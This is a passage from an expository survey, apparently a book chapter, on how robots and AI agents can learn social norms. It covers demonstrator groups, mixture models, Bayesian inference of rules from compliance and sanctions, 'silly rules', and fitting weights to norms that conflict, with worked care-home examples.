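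The samples also differed in gender. Women made up 77.9 percent of the White participants and 51.8 percent of the Latino ones, and men shared more than women. The researchers put this gender effect at "about 10%", twice the size of the difference between the ethnic groups, though they report that the ethnic difference remained significant after they controlled for gender, age and politics. If the 10 percent means 0.1 onions per soup, the different share of women would produce about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap. The training demonstrations have the same imbalance, so some of the behavior the two agents learned may reflect gender rather than culture.

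### How little a group average says about a person

A gap of 0.10 onions is small compared with the spread within each group. If we treat both distributions as normal, the difference in onions shared between a random Latino participant and a random White participant has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of √(0.28² + 0.21²) = 0.35. The Latino participant then shares more about 61 percent of the time (Φ(0.10 / 0.35), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution), compared with 50 percent if the groups were identical. This approximation is rough because nobody can share fewer than zero onions, both standard deviations are larger than the means, and many pairs probably tie at zero.

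*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports in a footnote that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variance in sharing. Ethnic group alone explains about 4 percent, judging by the published means and standard deviations.

An agent tuned to a group learns the group's average. That can be good enough when the agent serves many people at once. For example, knowing the average behavior of Strasbourg's pedestrians would help the city time its traffic lights. But the average of an ethnic group is a poor guide for a robot that deals with one person, and acting on it is stereotyping even when the average is correct. The onion game suggests that a better guide is whether the person has just received help, which a robot can observe directly. Getting help in round 2 roughly doubled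 how much people shared, an effect at least as large as the difference between the groups.

### Ways to combine demonstrators

The pedestrian data make it easy to compare the options. Suppose an engineer trains a sidewalk delivery robot on equal numbers of pedestrians from Strasbourg and Nagoya who reached the crossing on a red light, and the robot samples its actions in the proportions it learned.

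| Approach | On red in Strasbourg | On red in Nagoya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pooled model | Crosses 41% of the time | Crosses 41% of the time |
| One model per city | Crosses 76% of the time | Crosses 6% of the time |
| Mixture that discovers clusters | Depends on whether it takes the people nearby for crossers or waiters | Same |
| Only the norms that every group keeps | May cross | May cross |
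| Every norm that any group keeps | Waits | Waits |
| Adapting to the people present | Crosses if they do | Crosses if they do |

The pooled model is the worst of these for anyone who has to predict what the robot will do. Training one model per group fixes this but gives each model less data. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in language models, using survey answers instead of behavior. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, and turned each country's most common answer into a statement of that country's norm. During training, another language model scored each answer +1 if it supported a relevant norm, −1 if it contradicted one and 0 otherwise.

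The researchers trained nine models for nine countries and one shared model for all nine. The shared model matched the survey better for eight countries, but the separate models did better for five on a questionnaire about national culture and for seven on content moderation in the local languages. Training scored each answer against the norms of one particular country, so the shared model did not have to average the countries' norms. A designer who pools demonstrations should at least record where each one came from.

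Learning only what all groups respect may or may not be cautious, depending on how the robot combines their norms. If it keeps only the norms that every group follows, it won't learn to wait at a red light, since most people in Strasbourg ignore it, and it may then cross in front of a waiting crowd in Nagoya. If it keeps every norm that any group follows, it waits in both cities, which offends nobody. But this second rule gets stricter with every group the designer adds. If each of 20 groups independently forbids a random 5 percent of actions, together they forbid 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The rule is also impossible to follow where norms conflict, as when one group drives on the left and another on the right.

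Adapting to the people present uses the most relevant evidence, but the robot may have very little of it when it has to act. A robot can also learn only so much about someone's priorities from their conduct. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test with a simulated agent that gave three values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The method recovered weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet behavior based on these weights scored almost the same on all three values as the original behavior. A robot could therefore fit in with a person while being fairly wrong about what that person cares about. This ambiguity, which also arose in the snack line, could cause trouble in a new situation, although the learned functions also compared worse courses of action correctly.

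### How a mixture model discovers groups

A mixture model assumes that the demonstrators belong to a few groups, each with its own way of behaving, and that their memberships are unlabeled. A standard way to fit one is expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing which group each person belongs to and updating the description of each group. Suppose a camera recorded Ana, Ben and Carla each passing someone in a hallway ten times, and they stepped to the right 8, 5 and 2 times, respectively.

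1. Choose the number of groups and a starting guess for each. With two groups of equal size, we might guess that members of group A step right 70 percent of the time and members of group B 40 percent.
2. Work out how likely each person is to belong to each group. Ana's record has a probability proportional to 0.7⁸ × 0.3² in group A and 0.4⁸ × 0.6² in group B. The first number is 22 times the second, so Ana belongs to group A with a probability of 96 percent. The same calculation gives 34 percent for Ben and 1 percent for Carla.
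3. Update the groups, counting each person in proportion to these probabilities. Group A now steps right 72 percent of the time and group B 33 percent, and group A makes up 44 percent of people.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

When the robot meets someone new, it uses the group sizes to estimate which group the person belongs to, then updates that estimate as it watches them move. With the numbers from the first round, one step to the right raises the probability of group A from 44 percent to just over 60 percent, and three in a row raise it to almost 90 percent. The robot can therefore adapt to each person without asking for anyone's ethnicity.

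*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this to the stated choices of 388 Swiss train travelers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The method assigns each traveler to the one group that best predicts their choices, then refits each group's weights on time, cost and comfort. All the groups define "comfortable" and "cheap" the same way and differ only in their weights.

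A single set of weights matched 80.7 percent of choices, two sets matched 81.5 percent and three matched 84.5 percent. With three sets, about 262 travelers cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. The single set had put nearly all its weight on comfort, so it gave little weight to cost, which mattered most to about a tenth of travelers.

These groups differed most in the purpose of their trips. Business travelers made up 23 percent of the group that cared about time, compared with 9 percent of the whole sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the group that cared about cost as they were overall. The same person could easily care about time on a Tuesday business trip and cost on a Saturday shopping trip. A robot that permanently assigned that person to one group would be treating a preference that depends on the trip as a fixed trait.

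The number of groups is also partly the researchers' choice. The method used as many groups as they allowed. Their score for balancing fit against separation was highest with two groups, but they preferred three because two barely improved the fit. A mixture model will also divide people who differ only by degree, as it would with Ana, Ben and Carla.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of actions. The reward is again a weighted sum, here of scores for how well an action fits each value, and each group has its own weights and policy. The researchers chose to learn from comparisons between pairs of recorded sequences because a reward inferred from demonstrations may separate the best behavior from the rest without ranking the rest correctly. They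 tested the method in synthetic environments.

A cluster of people who behave alike doesn't always have its own norm. A mixture model fitted to American drivers would probably find a cluster that speeds regularly. Most of those drivers may well expect others to disapprove of speeding, as most drivers do, which would mean they share the norm against it but often break it. A designer who assumed that each cluster had its own standards would build a car that treats speeding as acceptable for that cluster.

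### Who counts as the group

Researchers tend to define the group by whatever label is available. Pelé and colleagues used city, Zhao and colleagues used country, and Oliveira and colleagues used self-identified ethnicity. Oliveira and colleagues count anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there as Latino, so someone who arrived from Bolivia last year is in the same group as a third-generation Texan.

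Designers also cannot decide which group to learn from using the data alone. Gender predicted sharing better than ethnicity in the onion game, but the researchers did not train separate male and female agents, and few people would want a kitchen robot that became less helpful when it worked among women. A norm is a standard that people hold one another to, so a better group to learn from is the people who would object if someone broke it. For a norm about passing in the hallway, that group is everyone who uses the hallway, whatever their background.

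Even within the right boundary, the majority's behavior can outweigh a minority's. A model trained on all the onion players together would learn to share about 0.18 onions per soup, closer to the White average because there were more White participants. Weighting the groups equally would give 0.19. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the group averages were further apart or the minority were smaller.

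Zhao and colleagues take the most common answer as the norm, which removes dissent. If 55 percent of a country agrees with a statement and 45 percent disagrees, training punishes the model for giving the minority's answer. This is fine for a pure convention, such as which side of the counter the line forms on, because everyone gains from having a single answer. It is much harder to defend for questions about gender roles or religion. A lone dissenter also never forms a cluster. If one nurse leaves the room whenever colleagues discuss residents' health in front of them, most methods will treat this as noise, though it may be the best example in the recordings.

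Some people are missing from the data. The onion players were online workers with an average age of about 31. The pedestrian recordings cover working hours on weekdays. In the care home, residents who are too ill to leave their rooms never appear on the hallway camera, yet a noisy robot outside the door would disturb them most. More hallway footage still wouldn't include them, so somebody has to ask them or their families.

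Visitors cause the opposite problem, since they appear in the recordings without knowing the local norms. Pelé and colleagues removed tourists from their data, identifying them by their guides, clothes, maps and cameras. This makes sense for describing local behavior, though it will miss visitors who dress like locals and may mistake some locals for tourists. But a robot still has to share the sidewalk with tourists. People from different countries prefer different distances from strangers, so the usual local distance may feel too close to a visitor. The robot can reasonably give little weight to visitors' behavior when learning the local norm, while still leaving them more room.

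### Local customs and a common floor

The case for adapting to local customs is strongest when a norm mainly helps people predict one another. If everyone in a building passes on the left, a robot that passes on the right gets in the way, and no universal principle makes passing on the right correct. Customs also change, and an agent that keeps observing people can adjust. Defenders of adaptation can also argue that a supposedly universal code is often one group's local code. Zhao and colleagues make this point about language models, which tend to reflect Western views because so much of their training text comes from Western countries.

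One argument for a common floor, a set of rules the agent keeps wherever it works, is that some customs harm people who live under them. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could pick up a community's stereotypes and prejudices by learning from it, and note that children acquire racial biases by watching adults. If nurses answer some residents' calls more slowly because of their ethnicity, a robot that learns from the nurses will do the same, and it will appear well adapted to the ward.

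They suggest filtering what the agent learns from and what it does, so that it doesn't discriminate, break the law or violate the principles that govern conduct in that society. This would catch the slow responses if somebody thought to check for them, but it would not help much where the law permits the discrimination. A minimum standard that protects people there has to be based on something other than local practice, such as the principle of generalization that Kim, Hooker and Donaldson defend.

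Most people on both sides could probably accept an agent that follows local custom on matters of convention and keeps to the minimum standard where someone could be seriously harmed. They would then disagree about which norms belong in each category. Crossing on red looks like a local custom in Strasbourg, where a robot that waits will be in the minority, but it can also cause serious harm. Pelé and colleagues cite Australian research that found the risk of a collision to be eight times higher on red than on green, and they found that pedestrians in both Strasbourg and Nagoya sometimes follow others across. A robot that crossed on red could therefore lead someone into traffic. Waiting delays it by less than a minute, and people in a hurry can walk around it, so it should wait in both cities.

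## Inferring a rule from compliance, violations and disapproval

A robot that watches the right people still has to work out which rule, if any, explains what they do, and one way is Bayesian inference. The robot starts with a list of candidate rules and a prior, which is the probability it gives each rule before watching anyone. It also needs an estimate of how likely people are to take each action when a given rule is in force and when it isn't. As it watches, it raises or lowers the probability of each rule depending on whether the rule makes the observed actions more or less likely.

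### Crossing the lawn

Suppose the care home has a lawn between the main building and the greenhouse, with a path around it. The only candidate rule is that nobody may cross the lawn, and its prior is 0.1. Crossing saves time, so 80 percent of people would cut across if there were no rule. If there is one, 10 percent still do. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the rule exists divided by the probability that it doesn't:

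new odds = old odds × P(action | rule) / P(action | no rule).

The odds that the rule exists start at 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. Each person who walks around multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and each person who crosses multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. We also assume that onlookers are 50 times more likely to rebuke someone for crossing if the rule exists.

| What the robot sees | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the rule |
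| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.10 |
| One person walks around | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Five people walk around | 4.5⁵ ≈ 1,845 | 0.995 |
| Four walk around and one crosses | 4.5⁴ × 0.125 ≈ 51 | 0.85 |
| Same, and someone rebukes the one who crosses | 51 × 50 ≈ 2,560 | 0.997 |

A violation that draws a rebuke is stronger evidence for the rule than compliance is. It multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.125 × 50 = 6.25, while seeing someone walk around multiplies them by 4.5.

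The calculation treats the five people as making separate decisions. If the last four just followed the first, the robot has seen only one decision, and its belief should be 0.33 instead of 0.995.

### When the lawn is muddy

The result also depends on how many people would cross if there were no rule. The lawn behind the building isn't on the way to anywhere, so perhaps 10 percent of people step on it whether or not there is a rule. Staying off it is then equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is 1, and the robot learns nothing about whether a rule exists, however many people it watches.

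Mud has nearly the same effect. Suppose that after heavy rain only 10 percent of people would cross without a rule, and 2 percent with one. Seeing five people walk around then raises the robot's belief in a rule from 0.10 to only 0.15. A robot that still assumed 80 percent would reach 0.995 from the same recordings, even though people may be walking around only to keep their shoes clean.

More footage does not correct a wrong baseline. If the robot assumes that 10 percent of people would cross the mud without a rule, but the true figure is 2 percent, people with no rule will behave exactly as it expects them to behave under one, and with enough footage it will become nearly certain that a rule exists.

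The robot can better tell a rule from a dislike of mud by watching people when their temptation to cross varies. Once the lawn dries, people who were avoiding the mud start to cross, while people who were following a rule mostly don't. With these numbers, two people who walk around the lawn on a dry day provide as much evidence of a rule as 35 who do so on a muddy day. The same approach works for the prayer corner in the common room, where the robot should pay most attention when the corner has the only free chairs.

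Disapproval is also evidence of a rule, since few people would scold someone for getting their own shoes wet. If a sixth person crosses the mud and gets a rebuke, the robot's belief rises from 0.15 to 0.63, assuming that a rebuke is still 50 times more likely if the rule exists. That may be too high in wet weather, because a cleaner might be objecting to mud on the carpet. The robot then needs to consider a second rule, against bringing mud indoors. A rebuke on a dry day would help it tell the two apart, because it fits only the rule about the lawn.

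### How people separate norms from desires

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They recruited 200 Americans online and showed them two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table after a meal, while Casey watches unnoticed and can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

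The researchers compared three models of how a norm affects behavior. In the joint-effect model, norms and desires both influence actions, but a norm does not change what anyone wants. In the desire-mediation model, a norm influences actions only by changing what people want. In the fully connected model, a norm influences actions both directly and by changing what people want. They also tried one model with desires but no norm and one with a norm but no desires.

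Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were initially, and how likely each action was with and without them. The researchers put these estimates into the models to calculate what someone should believe after seeing the characters act. They compared the results with the judgments of other participants, who estimated how likely the norm and the desires were after a given action. The table shows the correlations.

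| Model | Trays | Littering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The fully connected model had the highest average correlation, but its lead over the joint-effect model was small (0.939 to 0.931), and it did worse than both of its main alternatives on the tray story. Each correlation also rests on a small number of average judgments. Participants' direct answers are better evidence for the fully connected model. They thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if a norm existed, which contradicts the joint-effect model. They also thought the norm made returning it more likely whether or not Bailey wanted to, which contradicts the desire-mediation model. The littering story gave the same pattern.

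In both stories, participants' belief in the norm fell after a breach and rose again after a rebuke. The experiment shows less about compliance, because many participants were already certain that these familiar norms existed, so their belief had little room to rise. Tan and Ong suggest using a less familiar setting in future experiments.

If norms change what people want, designers can't reliably estimate temptation by asking residents whether they would like to cross the lawn. Residents who have internalized the rule may no longer want to cross, even if they would have done so without it. It would be better to watch people at a similar lawn that has no rule.

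### Inferring many rules at once

A care home has many rules, and many require a series of actions. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) extended Bayesian inference to sets of rules like these, using only simulated agents. The agents collect apples in a grid world. Apples grow back faster when more apples surround them, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Some agents are cleaners, some are farmers, and some have no special job.

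Oldenburg and Tan start from a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward. They add norms, which are functions that classify an agent's history of states and actions as compliant or not. A prohibition specifies an action and an effect that the action must not have, such as entering a cell that has apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30 percent of the river is dirty, a cleaner has to clean it within 20 steps.

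Because the rules can refer to past events, an agent can represent an obligation that outlasts the event that triggered it. The agent normally maximizes reward while obeying the prohibitions, but when an obligation is triggered, the agent switches to planning how to fulfill it.

To update its beliefs, the learner needs to know how likely each action would be under each rule. In the lawn example, the designer supplied these numbers. Here the learner calculates them by planning as if it were the other agent:

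P(action | rule) ∝ exp(Q).

Q is the total reward that the other agent can expect after taking the action, including any penalty for breaking the rule. When an agent passes up apples that it could easily have taken, it gives up a lot of reward, so the learner raises its belief in a rule that would explain the choice. The learner's belief hardly changes if the apples were on the far side of the map.

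The learner also assumes that all the agents share one set of rules, already know them, and nearly always comply. This makes learning much easier, because the learner can combine its observations of everyone without working out what each agent believes. The assumption of shared rules fails if the residents of the east and west wings have different customs.

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed five rules, and the learner had a list of 68 candidates that included them. The learner inferred most of the five in that time, whereas Oldenburg and Tan say that methods based on trial and error need millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the learner already had a reasonably accurate model of the world and a list containing the correct rules.

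By the end, the learner was at least 95 percent confident in 83 percent of the correct rules on average. But only 32 percent of the rules it was that confident in were correct, so it believed roughly 13 rules, 4 of them correct. Some of the others were near-duplicates, because the learner updated its belief in each rule separately. The same behavior could support a rule about a river that is 30 percent dirty and another about one that is 40 percent dirty. These duplicates probably do little harm.

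Other errors were like the muddy lawn. The learner wrongly inferred a rule that agents must not move when more than 55 percent of the river is dirty. Cleaners kept the river below that level, so nobody ever moved when it was dirtier. Oldenburg and Tan call such rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions."

The opposite error occurred with a rule requiring farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase a moving cleaner to pay, and they often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence against the rule, and its belief in the rule averaged only 0.4 at the end. A care-home robot could make the same mistake on a ward where nurses have a duty to answer every call within a minute but often can't because there are too few of them.

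### How norms persist and appear from nothing

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms survive when the population changes. They simulated six agents with limited lifespans and replaced each agent that died with a newcomer who believed only weakly in every rule. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for just 50 steps. The obligations mostly died out, even with lifespans of 600 steps.

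Newcomers could see all five other agents obey the prohibition, but only one of those agents had the same job as the newcomer and therefore the same obligations. Every 10 steps, the agents also chose at random which rules to obey, in proportion to their belief in each. They often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left newcomers with less to learn from.

In another experiment, three learning agents started with no shared norms and converged on some. One agent would try a rule, the others would take this as evidence that the rule existed and start to follow it, and their compliance would strengthen all three agents' belief in it. Many of the resulting rules served no purpose. If a care home had several robots that learned from one another, they could create a rule about the lawn that no resident knew of. The simplest precaution is to have the robots ignore one another's behavior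 when they infer what people expect.

### Learning from public sanctions

The simulated agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learn their group's norms by watching who punishes whom, whereas Oldenburg and Tan's agents never punished one another. Every agent can see every sanction, as if the whole group gossiped about it. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a shared database of car honks, which could help self-driving cars adapt to each city's customs.

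The agents learn in four steps.

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another with a beam, the system records what it saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval.
2. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a model that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent is looking at.
3. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and a penalty for zapping when it is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.
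4. The agent learns to maximize its task reward plus these bonuses and penalties. A zap freezes its target, and a second one soon afterwards costs 10 points, so agents also learn to avoid whatever the group punishes.

Training gives the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, so the classifier should flag conduct that draws more punishment than average, even if onlookers usually don't punish it. This is useful when punishment is rare. But in nearly every group, some conduct draws more punishment than average, so the classifier tends to flag something as disapproved of in any group.

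Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games where everyone does better if they coordinate. In one, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each color grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colors, and the other half prefer green. In the other game, agents choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean so that apples will grow. An agent's color shows what work it did last, so others can easily spot anyone who has been eating without working.

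In both games, groups with the classifier and the bonuses coordinated better and earned more in total than groups without them. The number of zaps hardly changed in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the benefit must have come from a change in whom players zapped rather than from less punishment.

The groups did not always settle on a good norm. If agents happened to plant blue berries early on and zapped those who didn't, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the whole group could end up planting a color that nobody preferred. This is fine for a robot that only needs to fit in, because blue is the norm in that group.

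Once agents stop doing something, nobody punishes it, so the classifier gets no new examples of punishment and may stop predicting disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps to prevent this. When they let training continue in the pollution game, earnings rose early and then fell, but they couldn't establish whether worse predictions were the cause. A frozen classifier also can't follow later changes in the norm, so a robot in a care home would do better to keep training on a mix of old and new examples.

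Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than agents that saw every sanction. A single robot in a care home is closer to the first case, since it misses whatever happens in other rooms. The classifier also processed only one image at a time, so it could recognize an agent of the wrong color but would miss most breaches that depend on what someone did a minute earlier.

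### Why pointless rules matter

Groups enforce some rules that have no obvious use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "important" if following it directly benefits someone else, and "silly" if it doesn't. By this definition, a speed limit is important and a dress code is silly, even if people care deeply about it.

Their main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers over a grill, use only dark feathers, and make far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9. An agent that inferred the purpose of this work might keep the steps that make an arrow fly well and drop the rest.

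That would be a mistake, because the other steps are norms. One clue is that they take a lot of extra work, which few people would do if nobody expected it. Better evidence is that other Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and that he does not socialize with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules, which govern behavior with no material stakes, help people see whether their group enforces its rules. In their simulation, group members meet in pairs, and some of them punish anyone who breaks a rule. Membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and agents leave when they no longer expect to benefit. Silly rules add extra meetings in which agents can see who punishes. If 90 percent of meetings involve silly rules, an agent sees enforcement tested in nine extra meetings for each one with material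 stakes.

The researchers then made agents unsure how many of their group were punishers, when the true share was 60 percent. When agents lost little by showing they were willing to punish, about 75 percent of the groups in which 90 percent of the rules were silly survived to the end of the run, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When only 40 percent were punishers, so that leaving was the right choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. When agents were already confident about the number of punishers, silly rules were only a burden.

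*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) found a related benefit in simulated agents that learn by trial and error. Groups of eight collected 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison cut the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1, but it took effect only after 100 steps, so agents had trouble working out which berry was responsible. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry visibly marked the agent. Agents gained 15 points for punishing a marked agent, which lost 35, and lost 20 points for punishing an unmarked one. Other groups had both this taboo and a second one against a harmless berry.

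Groups with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with both taboos avoided it better than groups with only the useful one, apparently because they practiced punishing more early in training. Unlike some groups with one taboo, they also never relapsed into punishing agents at random. But the extra taboo increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training. The peer-reviewed version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

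This is limited evidence about inferring norms, because the game's rules set which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for enforcing the taboos. In both studies, silly rules are useful mainly as practice or as information about enforcement. For example, if care-home residents object whenever someone takes the wrong chair at dinner, a robot can infer that they speak up readily and treat their silence about something else as better evidence that they permit it.

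Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an agent should not expect all rules to vary equally from place to place. A robot that moves to another care home should expect to find a rule against blocking the fire exit, but not one that reserves the chair by the window for a particular resident. It can build these expectations into its priors. It should also learn how much weight people give to each rule, so that it doesn't treat them all as equally important when it can't follow every one.

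### When sanctions mislead

The robot may rarely see a sanction. If 10 percent of people cross the lawn despite the rule, and onlookers rebuke 5 percent of those who do, the robot has to watch 200 people on average to see one rebuke. Silence after a crossing is then only weak evidence against the rule. If onlookers would rebuke 5 percent of crossers with the rule and 0.1 percent without it, a rebuke is 50 times more likely under the rule, but silence multiplies the odds that the rule exists by only 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.95. With rates of 50 percent and 1 percent, the ratio would be the same, but silence would roughly halve the odds. The robot therefore needs to know how often people rebuke violators, as well as how much more likely the rule makes a rebuke.

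People also sanction some individuals more readily than others. If the groundskeeper dislikes teenagers, he might rebuke 50 percent of those who cross when there is a rule and 40 percent when there isn't. His rebuke of a teenager then multiplies the odds that there is a rule by 1.25 instead of 50. After four people have walked around and a teenager has crossed, the rebuke raises the robot's belief from 0.85 to 0.88 instead of 0.997. Disapproval from several people who don't share his dislike would be much better evidence. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents also had selfish reasons to zap, such as getting rid of a competitor for a berry, and these zaps also counted as disapproval in the records.

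Even an impartial onlooker may be reacting to something other than a norm. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), unfamiliar behavior tends to make people uncomfortable and therefore less friendly toward the person doing it. A new resident might get hostile looks just for eating with chopsticks. The same work cites experiments in which people angered by an unrelated video punished more than people made happy by a video. Customs about punishment also vary substantially between societies (*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, 2026), so a robot cannot assume that a frown means the same thing everywhere.

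Current language models are poor at working out which rule a sanction is for. Li and colleagues test them on learning from sanctions in NormGym. Wynn and colleagues had a language model join two others that were discussing exam questions. The two shared their answers only if the newcomer followed a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because." These two models also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the habits most.

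Asking a model to compare accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying but did not stop it. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy unnecessary actions less when doing so has a downside, but the models kept copying and often could not fit both the norm and the answer within the limit. One remedy is to change only one feature of a message and check whether it still gets a refusal. A robot can safely test a greeting this way, but it shouldn't deliberately break a possible hygiene rule to see whether people object.

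Vinitsky and colleagues' bonus for punishing what the group punishes would also lead a robot to enforce bad norms. If staff regularly scolded residents for speaking Spanish in the common room, the robot would start scolding them for it too. The bonus helped norms emerge among simulated agents that had none. A care home already has people who enforce its norms, so a designer can leave out the bonus and use a classifier to predict what those people will object to.

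## Learning how people weigh norms that conflict

Suppose a care-home resident has a stroke, no ambulance is free, and a nurse drives her to the hospital. He must break either the norm against driving fast through town or the norm of getting a sick person help as quickly as possible, so he can't decide what to do from a list that contains both. An exception for emergencies would still leave open how serious the emergency must be and how fast he may go. A designer could rank the rules, as some proposals for self-driving cars do, but a strict ranking with health on top would justify driving at any speed to save one second.

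The nurse's actions are evidence of how he weighs the two norms. Few drivers could say how many minutes they would speed to save a patient one minute, but we might infer it from a record of their trips.

### Fitting weights to behavior

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, estimate such weights from demonstrations. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, the notation used for the consent rule. To measure how badly someone breaks a norm, they count the fewest time steps one would have to delete from the record for the rest to comply, with later steps counting for less. The total cost is

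cost = w₁ × (steps deleted for norm 1) + w₂ × (steps deleted for norm 2) + …

where each w is the weight of a norm. A minute of speeding past a school therefore costs as much as a minute on an empty road. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that the badness of breaking a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long it lasts.

Suppose the nurse has three options, and ignore the discount on later steps.

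| Option | Minutes until the hospital | Minutes of speeding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep to the limit | 12 | 0 |
| Speed on the main road only | 10 | 4 |
| Speed all the way | 9 | 9 |

Let h be the weight on each minute the resident waits and s the weight on each minute of speeding, with h + s = 1. Speeding on the main road saves two minutes of waiting but requires four minutes of speeding, so it is worthwhile if h is more than twice s. Speeding on the side streets as well saves one more minute but requires five more minutes of speeding, so it is worthwhile only if h is more than five times s. If a nurse speeds only on the main road, h must therefore be between 0.67 and 0.83.

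Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm finds the weights in four steps.

1. It treats every action that the demonstrator took at least once in a situation as permissible there, and gives these actions equal probability.
2. It picks some weights and calculates the expected cost of each action. It then predicts that the demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a higher β means a stronger preference for the cheapest action.
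3. It compares the observed probabilities P with the predicted ones Q by their relative entropy, also called KL divergence. This is the sum of P × log(P / Q) over all actions, and it is zero when the two match.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the relative entropy, added up over the situations the demonstrator meets, and repeats.

With β = 2 and equal weights, the nurse's options have costs of 6, 7 and 9. The model gives a 12 percent probability that he speeds only on the main road, so the relative entropy is log(1 / 0.12), or about 2.1. With h = 0.75, the costs are 9, 8.5 and 9, the probability rises to 58 percent, and the relative entropy falls to 0.55. This is the best fit, because 0.75 is halfway between the two thresholds. A nurse whose true h was 0.7 or 0.8 would drive the same way, so the estimate would still be 0.75.

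A different trip can narrow the range. If three minutes of speeding on another road would save one minute, and the nurse keeps to the limit there, then h is below 0.75. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that an agent could pose new dilemmas to people to learn their weights, so in this case it would not have to wait for another stroke.

Step 1 suits a perfect demonstrator better than a person because it doesn't account for how often someone does something. A nurse who speeds on one trip in a hundred is treated the same as one who speeds on half of them.

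The experiment used simulated demonstrators that followed Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planning algorithm. They moved around a 3-by-3 grid under two norms: always be in the "good" top-left cell, and never be in the "bad" cell below it. They started in the bottom-left corner, so the direct route led through the bad cell. For each set of weights, the learner received ten episodes of ten steps, along with the two real norms and two false ones that required the opposite.

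| What the demonstrator does | True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Recovered weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| Goes around it through the center | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| Goes around it along the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

The learner gave the false norms weights of at most 0.066. Its policy matched the demonstrator's in every cell in the first three cases, but chose some wrong actions in the last. In the first row, the demonstrator weighted both norms equally, while the learner gave the good cell twice the weight of the bad one. Any demonstrator whose weight on the bad cell was less than 1.82 times the weight on the good one would have taken the same route. In a grid with a longer detour around a bad cell, the learner might walk through the cell when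 the demonstrator would have avoided it.

The designer must also supply the list of norms, and the method gets slower as the list grows. At each step, the planner considers every combination of norms it could suspend. With 20 norms, there are over a million combinations. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this impractical for real systems.

### Norms that apply only in some contexts

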